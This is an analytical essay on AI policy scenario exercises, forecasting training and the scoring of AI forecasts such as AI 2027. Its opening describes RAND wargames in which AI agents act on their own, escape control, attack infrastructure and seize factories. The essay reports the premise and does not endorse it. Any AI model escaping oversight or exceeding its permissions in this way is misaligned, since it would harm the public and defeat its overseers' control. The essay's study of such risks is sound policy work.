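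*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four games about losing control of AI, the first of which was held in spring 2025. Ten to 16 players meet for two hours, without preparation, and play the officials who advise the American president on national security. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, players learn that AI agents acted on their own, have spread around the world and are taking control of factories.

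Players' first-turn proposals depended on whom they suspected of the attack. If they suspected China, they treated the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted China in an international coalition. If they suspected an AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time, so players wanted a faster way to identify the attacker. They also looked for "no-regret" responses, which would be worth taking whoever had attacked. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

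In some games, the facilitator also asked what somebody could have done before the attack. Players in all four games wanted to be able to shut down infected machines. In two games, they worked backwards to how off switches would get into so many products, and they raised concerns about security, civil rights and whether the government could work with all the companies involved. An attacker might also use an off switch that a government can operate remotely, and this risk is easy to overlook during an imaginary attack.

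Of the 50 players in the four games, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In one game, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. The list of requests therefore mixes what officials would want with what analysts think officials would want.

RAND has used the format for many other crises. The table lists three of them, from Predd, Chessen and Smith's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (2025) and RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* and *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*.

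| Crisis | Games | Some of what players wanted |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents escape control and attack infrastructure. | 4, from spring 2025 | Rapid analysis of AI systems, backups for infrastructure, a back channel to China |
| China starts a $200 billion project to build AGI within 12 months, and an American company says it has already done so. | 6, published in October 2025 | Ways to check claims about AI capabilities, a framework for working with AI companies |
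| China exploits American anger about AI, then attacks AI infrastructure. | 7, June 2025 to April 2026 | Faster identification of the attacker, clearer links between federal and state officials, joint responses with allies |
| AI disrupts the economy. | 26, April 2025 to May 2026 | Real-time data on the job market, emergency spending that starts at a set level of job loss, trials of basic income and shorter working weeks |

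Another RAND report covers 26 games from June 2025 to February 2026. Each used one of five scenarios, including Cyber Surprise, Remote Control and European Energy. RAND also reports on 17 games from October 2025 to February 2026 that took place in Europe or used European scenarios. The reports overlap, so adding these numbers would count some games twice. For example, both reports on 26 games include the Business and Civil Society scenario. By October 2025, Girven had counted 52 games and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per two-hour game. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total in the hundreds.

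RAND has also run these exercises with government officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. Such officials can identify gaps in their own ministries more reliably than analysts can.

The same crisis can lead players to opposite strategies. In the games about a race to AGI, players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's, while those who worried most about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. Players also disagreed about whether the first country to build AGI would keep its advantage, and those who thought so wanted to bypass the government's usual procedures. The scenario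 didn't settle which danger was greater or whether the advantage would last, so the players relied on what they already believed. If an organiser reports only that "players recommended faster development", that recommendation probably reflects the beliefs of the particular people who played.

Some of RAND's findings are also about people who weren't playing. In the games about a Chinese influence campaign, players including law students, researchers and former officials acted out a meeting of the president's advisers. The players concluded that hostile stories succeed because their audience already distrusts the government and AI companies, not because the stories are convincing. That may be true, but no audience was there to react, so the games show only that the players believed it.

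### Matching harms to the people who could prevent them

People without any official role can also say who should do what. For *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) recruited 40 Americans online and showed each of them three short scenarios about generative AI in the news, each illustrating one of ten harms, such as unemployment, fake news or addiction. After each scenario, participants named four people or organisations that could prevent the harm and said what each should do. The researchers merged duplicates and dropped ideas that no policy could carry out, such as families holding interventions for relatives addicted to AI-generated content. This left 228 "stakeholder-action pairs", which combined 12 kinds of actor with 41 kinds of action. Participants most often named government (27 percent of pairs), technology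 companies (26 percent) or news publishers (21 percent).

Another 86 people then rated how much they agreed with each proposal and what priority it should have. Agreement averaged 5.65 out of 7, and raters gave 48 percent of the proposals high priority and only 19 percent low priority. High ratings are predictable when raters don't have to choose between proposals. The ratings would have been more useful to a policymaker if each person had been able to fund only three.

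Small differences in the ranking also mean little. The study was designed to give each pair about 16 ratings, and ratings of the same pair typically varied by 1.5 points, so chance alone could easily make the averages of two pairs differ by half a point.

Nobody asked the raters whether a proposal could work. Barnett and colleagues considered this later, when they turned the results into one-page fact sheets for policymakers with help from a team member who specialises in regulation. Hiring more fact-checkers seemed unrealistically expensive, and automating the work ran into technical limits. Having governments punish people who spread false information looked politically dangerous. A group could catch some of these problems itself if the organiser asked about cost and side effects before the vote.

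### Rewriting a story as if a law applied

Raters gave high priority to transparency, which mostly meant labelling AI-generated content or explaining why an AI gives a particular answer. An earlier study, *Simulating Policy Impacts* (Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024), tested a transparency law by adding it to scenarios. The researchers had GPT-4 write stories set in 2029 about harms from AI in the news. They then gave the model the transparency rules in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act and had it rewrite each story as if those rules were in force. They discarded harms that the model couldn't depict reliably and kept 117 pairs of stories about 39 harms.

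In all, 234 people in the United States rated stories from 1 to 5, with six people reading each pair. Half read the original first and half read the rewritten version first. With the law, the average severity rating fell by 0.38 from 3.66, and the average rating for the number of people affected fell by 0.23 from 3.79. Plausibility averaged 3.94 for the originals and barely changed. The law made stories about copyright, loss of control and lost jobs noticeably less severe, but the researchers found no significant change for security, social cohesion or education.

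These figures measure how serious a story seems after GPT-4 has imagined the law at work. In one original story, an invented scandal spreads until a candidate drops out of an election. In GPT-4's rewrite, the article about the scandal carries an "AI-generated" label, and readers all heed the fact-checkers. Raters would find that version less severe, but some of the people who wrote stories for Kieslich and colleagues pointed out that real readers may ignore the label and propagandists may leave it off.

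GPT-4 didn't give every story a happy ending, which counts in the method's favour. Severity didn't fall significantly in the stories about security, where a label shouldn't do much against hackers. But there were only six pairs of these stories, so the study could have missed a modest effect. A stricter test would also have the model rewrite the stories under an irrelevant law, such as one about food packaging. If severity fell about as much, most of the improvement would come from asking for a rewrite.

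The method is more useful for finding how a law could fail. An official could ask for three versions of each story, in which people obey the law, ignore it or find a way around it, then ask people who know the industry which version is most realistic and what wording would prevent the others.

### Working backwards from a future people want

A pair such as "government: regulate AI in schools" leaves out why the government would act and what might stop it. Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues (2025), in *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues*, asked citizens about both in workshops in July and August 2024, with 30 people in Nigeria, 23 in Japan and 23 in Germany. The workshops lasted six hours in Nigeria and Germany, and three and a half in Japan.

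Groups of four to seven people tried out generative AI and then chose education, public services or the arts as their topic. They mapped the consequences with a version of the Futures Wheel, voted on which ones most deserved discussion, and rated how likely and how serious these were. Then they agreed on an aim and filled in a worksheet that asked:

- who would benefit
- who was responsible for achieving the aim
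- which actions would help
- what or who stood in the way
- what would motivate those responsible
- who would miss out or come to harm

All five Nigerian groups chose education. Their worksheets included a proposal for a generative AI department within the education ministry to draft rules for schools. They listed obstacles including a lack of funding and political will, and schools that refuse to apply the rules. They also noted that people without internet access would miss out. These worksheets could be more useful to a minister than a list of popular actions, because they show what is likely to hold up a plan.

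The last step was backcasting, in which participants worked backward from a future where the group had achieved its aim to the measures that would have led there. Facilitators handed out cards with examples of possible events and questions about them to help people think of the steps in between.

Suppose a group wants every pupil in the country to have a good AI tutor by 2036. For that to happen, schools in the poorest districts need electricity and fast internet by 2034, so parliament has to approve the money by 2031. Parliament is unlikely to pay unless the ministry can show that the tutors help, so the ministry has to start a trial by 2028 and hire people to run it in 2027, the year after the exercise.

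Working backwards finds steps that the goal depends on, but completing them all doesn't guarantee success. The trial might show that the tutors don't help, or a cheaper tool might make them obsolete. The plan is also built for a single future, so before acting on it, the group should check whether its early steps would still be useful in futures it doesn't want. A team that can run a fair trial of educational software is useful even if AI progress stalls, while a ten-year contract with one tutoring company may not be.

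The starting question can also narrow the futures people consider. All 14 groups in the three countries kept generative AI in their desirable future. Hohendanner and colleagues find this noteworthy because the worksheet told participants that they didn't have to use it. But the groups began with questions such as what would happen if personal AI learning companions became standard in education, and they had spent part of the day using AI. Participants had also volunteered for a workshop on AI and were, on average, interested in it and fairly positive about it. The result is weak evidence that the public wants AI in schools, though it is good evidence that interested people can think of uses for AI they would welcome.

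### Comparing responses across scenarios

A group that has proposed several responses can score each one in every scenario. The invented example below uses the four futures from the grid of AI growth and control, and higher scores mean better results. Response A is a licensing scheme for AI developers, response B is a government team that can test any kind of AI system, and response C is a programme to protect hospitals and banks against misuse of AI. The government can afford only one.

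| Response | Fast growth, concentrated control | Fast growth, dispersed control | Slow growth, concentrated control | Slow growth, dispersed control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: licensing | 10 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| B: testing team | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| C: protection | 3 | 8 | 4 | 7 |

Licensing does well if a few companies control AI, and protection does well if many do. The testing team is never the best choice, but it never scores below 5. This makes it a robust response, meaning one that does acceptably well in every scenario considered.

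One way to choose without probabilities is to compare regrets. A response's regret in a scenario is the best score possible there minus the response's own score. In the scenario with fast growth and concentrated control, the best possible score is 10 and B scores 6, so B's regret is 4.

| Response | Fast, concentrated | Fast, dispersed | Slow, concentrated | Slow, dispersed | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
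| A: licensing | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| B: testing team | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| C: protection | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 7 |

A planner who wants to minimise the worst regret chooses B. Strictly, an action is "no-regret" only if it is the best choice in every scenario, and none of the three responses is. RAND's players used the term more loosely, for actions worth taking no matter who attacked, although isolating a data centre that turns out to be clean could be an expensive mistake.

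If the first scenario now has a probability of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1, A averages 0.7 × 10 + 0.1 × (2 + 6 + 3) = 8.1, B averages 5.8 and C 4.0. Licensing (A) is clearly the best choice on average, and the robust response (B) scores 2.3 points lower. B may still be the better choice if a score of 2 means a disaster from which the country can't recover, because averaging counts a fall from 3 to 2 as no worse than a fall from 10 to 9.

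Regret also depends on which responses are on the list. Suppose someone proposes D, a government takeover of the leading AI company, which scores 13 in the first scenario and 0 in the other three. D has a worst regret of 8, so a planner using this rule wouldn't choose it. But it raises the best score in the first scenario to 13, which increases B's worst regret to 7 while A's stays at 6. The planner switches from the testing team (B) to licensing (A) because of a proposal that nobody will adopt. Groups that use regret should therefore first remove proposals that have no chance of being adopted, then check whether the winner changes when they drop one of the remaining responses.

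The choice of scenarios has a similar effect. Without the first scenario, B and C both have a worst regret of 2. Dropping that scenario as too unlikely would be the kind of unspoken probability judgement that Wheatcroft and colleagues warned about. But keeping it lets a very unlikely future influence the worst regret as much as a very likely one.

### Planning without agreed probabilities

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), advises planners to spend less time debating precise probabilities and instead prepare for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, especially ones for which nobody is ready. Defence planners already prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

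Sarma and colleagues have good reasons to distrust precise numerical forecasts. When they wrote, nobody could check how well forecasters predict AGI, because it hadn't arrived. Small teams built the most influential forecasting models, and outsiders have rarely tested them systematically. Even a reliable forecast may not help an official much, because knowing that an event has a 20 percent chance doesn't tell them whether a particular policy would make it less likely. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to estimate how the chances would change under different policies.

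In the example with licensing and the testing team, their advice is right about precise probabilities, but a planner still needs a rough one. If the other three scenarios are equally likely, licensing (A) has the best average result when the first scenario's probability is above 5/17, or about 29 percent, and protection (C) does when it is below 25 percent. Someone who gives the first scenario 40 percent and someone who gives it 90 percent should both choose licensing, so they don't need to agree on the number. B, the robust response, has the best average result only between 25 and 29 percent, so a planner who always chooses the robust response will often accept a lower average result to guard against the worst one.

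The advice works best for plans that cost little until somebody uses them. A government can justify spending a few weeks each on plans for a rogue AI, mass unemployment and a biological attack without estimating how likely each one is. But if it has to choose between spending a billion on licensing and spending it on hospital security, it needs at least a rough idea of which future is more likely. The proposals from RAND's economic games include both kinds of plan. Emergency spending that starts only after job losses reach a set level costs little beforehand, while a team that can evaluate the most advanced AI systems costs money every year.

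Sarma and colleagues consider the risks of preparing too much as well as too little. A government that isn't ready for AGI in the early 2030s might face dangerous systems without safeguards. If AGI arrives only in 2050, a government that prepared early may have wasted money, favoured large companies that can afford to comply with regulation, and discouraged research. The harm from preparing too much is easy to underestimate because nobody can count the inventions that people never made. And if a catastrophe is bad enough, planners can use it to justify almost any expense, so the advice to prepare for consequential scenarios doesn't by itself limit how much a government should prepare.

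They recommend starting with investments that are useful whenever AGI arrives, such as technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, tracking of AI progress and forums for international coordination. Other policies depend on timing. Strict safety rules in the near term make sense if AGI is close, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it is further away. Governments should state such assumptions and decide in advance what would make them reconsider. Two possible signals are an AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks and AI doing more than half of AI research.

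This kind of flexibility can be very valuable. Suppose the government in the example starts with the testing team, learns which scenario it is in and then switches to the best response, losing one point to the delay. It scores 9, 7, 5 and 6 in the four scenarios. With a probability of 0.7 for the first scenario, the average is 8.1, the same as for licensing, and the worst regret is only 1. But if the government loses three points to the delay, the average drops to 6.1. Whether to wait therefore depends on how quickly AI advances and how long the government needs to change course.

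Sarma and colleagues recognise this problem. They suggest that economic policy can respond to job losses as they appear, but add that governments need years to set up better unemployment insurance and retraining. They also doubt that signals will trigger action automatically, since AI has already passed several supposedly remarkable thresholds without a dramatic change in policy. Their review brings together existing work and doesn't test whether governments that follow the advice do better. Language models drafted most of it, and RAND researchers checked and revised it.

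### Good proposals and familiar ones

Players in RAND's games kept asking to know more about what AI developers were doing, to find out sooner who was responsible for an attack, and to have a plan ready. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that players in games about biological risks also asked for monitoring, early warning and more intelligence. Proposals that come up in such different crises may be robust.

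It may also come up for other reasons. RAND's note-takers look for "capabilities" and "playbooks" (written response plans), and record even those that players only imply, so any game will produce a list of playbooks. Many players already work on AI policy or national security, where people routinely ask for more intelligence and better coordination. Asking for information is also an easy way for a divided committee to agree, because nobody has to give anything up.

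Among the stakeholder-action pairs, the most common suggestions were not necessarily the ones raters favoured. People named government more often than any other actor, but it accounted for only 10 percent of the five highest-priority proposals for each harm, behind publishers, technology companies and schools. Bans made up 7 percent of the original ideas, yet raters consistently put them near the bottom. Only one person suggested that technology companies should need users' consent to train personalisation algorithms on their data. An organiser who kept only repeated suggestions would have discarded this idea, but it was among the highest priorities for preventing a loss of control, with an average agreement of 6.24 out of 7.

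But people can also approve of a proposal because it is familiar. Fact-checking was the most common suggestion and the one raters valued most, accounting for 28 percent of the highest-priority proposals. People have heard of fact-checking and it sounds sensible, so they may support it without considering who would check millions of AI-generated articles. The raters also saw only a sentence about each proposal, which favours ideas that people already understand.

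To separate good proposals from familiar ones more directly, organisers could ask for proposals before anyone sees the scenario and again afterwards. An idea on the first list may still be good, but the scenario didn't produce it. Organisers could also give participants a limited budget and have each group explain in which future its favourite proposal would do harm.

RAND plans a more demanding test in later games. Players may start with some of the capabilities that earlier players asked for, such as a quick way to identify an attacker, or they may receive finished playbooks to criticise. If players know within minutes that an AI launched the attack and still can't agree on what to do, slow identification wasn't the main obstacle.

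## Whether scenario exercises improve judgement

A group can produce good proposals in an exercise without getting better at judging the future. An organiser who says an exercise works may mean any of four things, each of which needs its own test: that participants forecast more accurately afterwards, that their confidence better matches their accuracy, that they make better decisions, or only that they feel they learned something.

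| Claim | A test that could support it |
|---|---|
| Participants forecast more accurately. | Randomly assign people to the exercise or to another activity of the same length, ask everyone for probabilities, and wait for the events. |
| Their confidence is better calibrated. | Collect many forecasts from both groups and check, for example, whether about 70 percent of the events they called 70 percent likely happen. |
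| They make better decisions. | Give both groups the same decisions and follow the results, with enough decisions for luck to even out. |
| They learned something. | Test what both groups know before the exercise and some months later, instead of asking how much they learned. |

Most of the evidence from AI exercises is weaker than the evidence from any of these tests. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising, for instance, judged its effect on players by talking with them. The experiments with the As-If Machine used random assignment, but they measured closeness and attitudes, which can change without making anyone's forecasts more accurate. The strongest evidence on accuracy comes from geopolitics.

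### The forecasting tournament

In 2011, IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, began a tournament in which five university groups competed to forecast world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments that one group ran on its own forecasters. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned about 1,600 volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. They also randomly assigned each volunteer to work alone, to work alone but see other people's forecasts, or to join a team of up to 25. The results cover 85 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012.

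Each kind of training took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to think of new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees, which show possible futures as branches. It also warned them against predicting too much change, telling incoherent stories, and giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent. Probability training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence.

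The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. Suppose someone gave Berlusconi a 90 percent chance of leaving and a 10 percent chance of staying. He left, so the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If he had stayed, it would have been (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 2, and someone who answers 50 percent to every yes-or-no question gets 0.5.

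These are the average scores of people who worked alone, for questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Across all participants, those with scenario training forecast more accurately than those with no training, and those with probability training did better still. Both differences were statistically significant but small. For comparison, on yes-or-no questions, a forecaster who always gave the correct answer a 53 percent chance would score 0.44, and one who always gave it 55 percent would score about 0.41 (lower is better). Waiting for more news improved forecasts far more than either kind of training did.

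In teams, the benefit of scenario training disappeared as the questions went on. Scenario-trained teams scored better than untrained teams in the first week (0.36 against 0.42, where lower is better), the same in the middle (0.33), and slightly worse in the last week (0.24 against 0.22). The last gap is small enough that it could be due to chance. Still, considering more possibilities could plausibly help most when little is known and become a distraction once the answer is nearly clear.

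The ranking of the two kinds of training is also less certain than it looks. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed the first year with a smaller sample of 384 people who had each tried more than 30 questions. Among them, scenario training improved scores by 11 percent and probability training by 10 percent, which is effectively a tie. The organisers merged the two modules in the second year, so they never tested scenario training on its own again.

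In the fourth year, forecasters could tick which principles from their training they had used for each forecast. Forecasts based on comparisons with similar cases were significantly more accurate. Forecasts based on "wildcards", meaning accidents and other surprises, were neither more nor less accurate. These are only correlations, because forecasters chose which principle to use and when, but they don't suggest that imagining surprises made the training work.

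Training improved calibration too, although every group remained overconfident. When forecasters called an outcome certain soon after a question opened, they were right only about 70 percent of the time. The tournament is therefore evidence for the first two claims in the table of tests. However, the volunteers took a lesson that combined scenario thinking with decision trees and rules for coherent probabilities, and nobody knows which part helped. They also didn't take part in a day-long exercise built on someone else's scenario.

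### Scenarios that made experts less coherent

Philip Tetlock, who helped lead the tournament group, had earlier found less encouraging results. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes exercises in which experts worked through scenarios about the futures of Canada and Japan. As the experts considered each possibility in detail, they raised its probability without lowering the others enough, so the probabilities of mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100 percent. This happened most to the "foxes", experts who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better than the "hedgehogs", who explain events with one big idea. Foxes were probably more vulnerable because they could find every scenario somewhat plausible.

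An invented example shows when this would hurt. An expert assigns probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent to three possible futures for AI regulation. After the expert works through a scenario for each, the probabilities are 60, 45 and 35 percent, which add up to 140. Scaled back to 100, they become about 43, 32 and 25 percent. The expert's Brier score worsens from 0.26 to 0.49 if the future that first seemed most likely comes true, but improves from 1.26 to 0.85 if the one that seemed least likely does.

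Whether the exercise helped on average therefore depends on whether the expert had neglected unusual futures. If 60, 30 and 10 percent were the right probabilities, the exercise worsened the expected score from 0.54 to 0.59. If the expert had dismissed a future that had a one-in-four chance, the exercise improved the score.

The tournament's training included a warning about this mistake, which may be why scenario training helped there. But the two sets of exercises also differed in their participants, questions and length. An experimenter could separate these explanations by having one group work through scenarios and a second group do the same, then make its probabilities add up to 100 percent. If only the second group forecast better than people who had seen no scenarios, organisers could easily fix the problem by adding that step.

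### A hundred days and twenty-five years

The tournament's questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and the longest for 418. In that time, a forecaster can look up how often similar events have happened, assume that most things will stay the same, and revise the estimate as news arrives. One question asked whether government forces would be involved in a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20 percent, the usual rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as time passed. Then, in December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams did even worse on this question (1.44) than untrained people working alone (1.31), although the teams' approach was sensible and produced better forecasts overall.

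Someone estimating in 2026 how likely AI is to cause mass unemployment by 2045 has no comparable periods to count and may get no clear feedback for years. Considering more possibilities might help more over 19 years than over 100 days, because more can change, but it might also do more harm, because there is room for many more convincing stories. The tournament results don't show which is more likely.

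Researchers can test long-range forecasts, but they have to wait years for the outcomes. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting border changes. Accuracy fell faster with time for border changes than for nuclear weapons.

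To give the forecasters a fair chance, the researchers picked things that rarely change, of which between 5 and 25 percent changed over 25 years. AI changes much more often. The forecasters also had little time to think, and the samples were small. The study is good evidence that long-range forecasting isn't always hopeless, but nobody randomly assigned the forecasters to a scenario exercise, so an organiser can't use it to decide whether to hold one.

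### Experiments with planners

Companies usually use scenarios to make managers less sure of a single future and help them invest more wisely, rather than to win forecasting contests. There is little research on whether scenarios achieve these aims. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi, 2016) described evidence about the effect on executives' judgement as "almost nonexistent" and said that the few experiments contradicted one another.

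Paul Schoemaker, one of the early experimenters, reported in 1993 that people gave wider confidence ranges after working with scenarios. A manager who had put next year's sales between 90 and 110 million might now say between 80 and 125 million. People's ranges are often too narrow, so widening them usually helps, but they can also become too wide. To check, a researcher has to collect many ranges and count how often the true value falls inside. If managers say they are 90 percent sure of each range, about 90 in 100 should contain the true value. A manager whose ranges contain it 99 times in 100 has become too cautious, and will pay for capacity or insurance that the business doesn't need.

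In a 2013 experiment with students, Meissner and Wulf found that scenario planning reduced the framing effect, in which people choose differently when someone describes the same results as gains instead of losses. They also reported that it improved decision quality. Reducing the framing effect is a clear improvement, because a choice shouldn't depend on the wording. The improvement in quality is harder to interpret, because the students made no real investment that could succeed or fail.

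The most realistic experiments involved people deciding about their own field. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports three of them, all about transport infrastructure, which takes years to plan and can last for decades. Two to six days before the workshop, when participants hadn't yet seen the four scenarios, Phadnis and colleagues asked each of them whether to invest in particular pieces of infrastructure. The companies and agencies involved planned to use the results in their own long-range planning, so participants had more reason to take the task seriously than students usually do.

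Phadnis and colleagues found that working with several scenarios made the experts neither more nor less confident overall, contrary to earlier research. The experts rated an investment more favourably if it was useful in the scenario they were using, and less favourably if it wasn't.

These experiments are good evidence that scenarios change professional judgement in a direction the organiser can predict. A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of a scenario from that of talking to colleagues for a few hours, but discussion alone wouldn't explain why opinions moved up or down depending on the scenario.

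Experts who change their opinions after a scenario exercise may be responding to the choice of scenarios, even if they reason well within each one. Suppose an agency is considering a new container terminal, which would be busy if trade grew and nearly empty if factories moved back home. If trade grows in three of the four scenarios, the experts will probably end up favouring the terminal, and the person who chose the scenarios will have influenced the decision. The same could happen in a ministry whose AI scenarios mostly describe fast progress. To learn whether the experts' new opinions were better than their old ones, a researcher would have to follow the investments for decades and also know how the rejected ones would have performed.

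### Scoring "What 2026 Looks Like"

A scenario that gives dates can later be compared with events. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story about AI that covers each year from 2022 to 2026. He wrote it in much the same way as *AI 2027*, by guessing what would plausibly follow from each previous year.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) extracts 35 predictions from the first three years of the story and grades them:

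| Grade | Story's 2022 | Story's 2023 | Story's 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly correct or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Number of predictions | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

(The post gives totals of 8 partly correct and 6 wrong, which is an addition error.) The share of correct predictions falls from 78 percent for 2022 to 44 percent for 2024, as expected if each year's predictions build on guesses about the year before.

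The most impressive correct predictions included the amount of computing used for the largest training run in 2024 and AI companies having enough revenue by 2023 to recover the cost of training within about a year. One of the most clearly wrong ones was that new factories would end the chip shortage. The evaluator spent about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition. Some scores changed after Eli Lifland, who wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, commented on a first version. The grades give a useful rough impression, but another careful person might easily change five or six of the 35 grades.

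The best account of the later years is Collier's (2026) interview with Kokotajlo, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, in which Kokotajlo assesses his own predictions. Collier calls the essay "frighteningly accurate". Kokotajlo predicted that AI assistants would arrive in 2026 and that developers would get more out of models by letting them run for longer, write notes to themselves and check one another's work. He also predicted the fight between the United States and China over chips, though two years late. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots by 2026 and says the real number is already in the billions.

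Kokotajlo was wrong about how developers would build AI agents. He thought they would train language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web research. His biggest miss was the political prediction that AI propaganda and censorship would become so effective that American liberals and conservatives would use separate technology by 2026. He told Collier that he had basically missed this one, then added that AI's influence on opinion might be as big as he had predicted without anybody noticing. He could be right, since the people who run networks of bots don't publish their results, but a prediction can't be scored if nobody can tell whether it came true.

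### AI 2027 against events

*AI 2027* contains many more numbers, which should make it easier to score. Its own team did the first systematic grading. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) mainly measures how fast the real world is moving relative to the story. The team estimated that progress on the quantitative predictions for 2025 was about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule.

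Individual predictions varied a lot in accuracy. The story predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the story's $18 billion. The story put its leading company three to nine months ahead of the others, but the leading American companies were at most about two months apart.

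In April 2026, *AI 2027 Tracker*, a project from outside the team, counted 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Four were behind, 13 were "emerging", and nine couldn't be tested yet. That is 51 percent of all the predictions, or 61 percent of the testable ones. Sorting the 13 "emerging" predictions into successes and failures would change these figures considerably.

The AI Futures Project team graded itself again in August. Its modelling and evidence had improved by then, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and it put the pace at roughly 70 to 90 percent. Some of the rise may come from a change in method, because the team had dropped its old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor one about SWE-bench. It also reported two clear misses. China hadn't brought its AI projects together under the state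 by mid-2026, as it does in the story, and a survey of how much the public thinks about AI showed no increase. The team wondered whether it should have chosen a different survey.

The comparison changed again in November. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this would put AI's contribution to the speed of AI research five months ahead of the April 2025 story. The result surprised them; less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the chance of such a large effect by November at under 4 percent. On this measure, the story did better than a much newer mathematical model by some of the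 same people.

The estimate is uncertain, since METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old speed. Outsiders also can't check all of it. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed parts of the analysis, including its discussion of bottlenecks, from the published report.

Other data from the same month point the other way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than *AI 2027* projected, and that the gap is growing. Both results could be right, because they cover different companies and measure different things. METR studied Anthropic, which hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's. It measured how fast research was moving, while Naam looked at the length of the tasks AI can finish, and AI could speed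 up research a great deal by doing many short tasks. But in November 2026, someone who wanted to call the scenario right or wrong could pick whichever measure supported that view.

### What a score for one story can mean

The result depends on how the measures are combined as well as which ones are chosen. For 2025, AI Futures Project averaged within categories first and got between 58 and 66 percent of the predicted pace. A plain average of the individual predictions gives 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent. The team prefers the lower result because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considers less important than what AI can do. This argument is reasonable and goes against the team's own interest. But a reader who hears only "65 percent" will judge the scenario very differently from one who hears only "84 percent".

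Mistakes in a forecast's starting point also affect its score. The team had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025. Its estimate for the end of that year was close to what the story had assumed for the beginning, so this prediction scored badly even though AI had become much more useful in between. AI Futures Project suggests that the grade is arguably too harsh, though one can also say that a forecast that starts from a wrong estimate deserves to lose points. For coding tasks, the pace is 104 percent when measured against a central path from the team's 2025 model and 66 percent against the curve it published, which contained an error.

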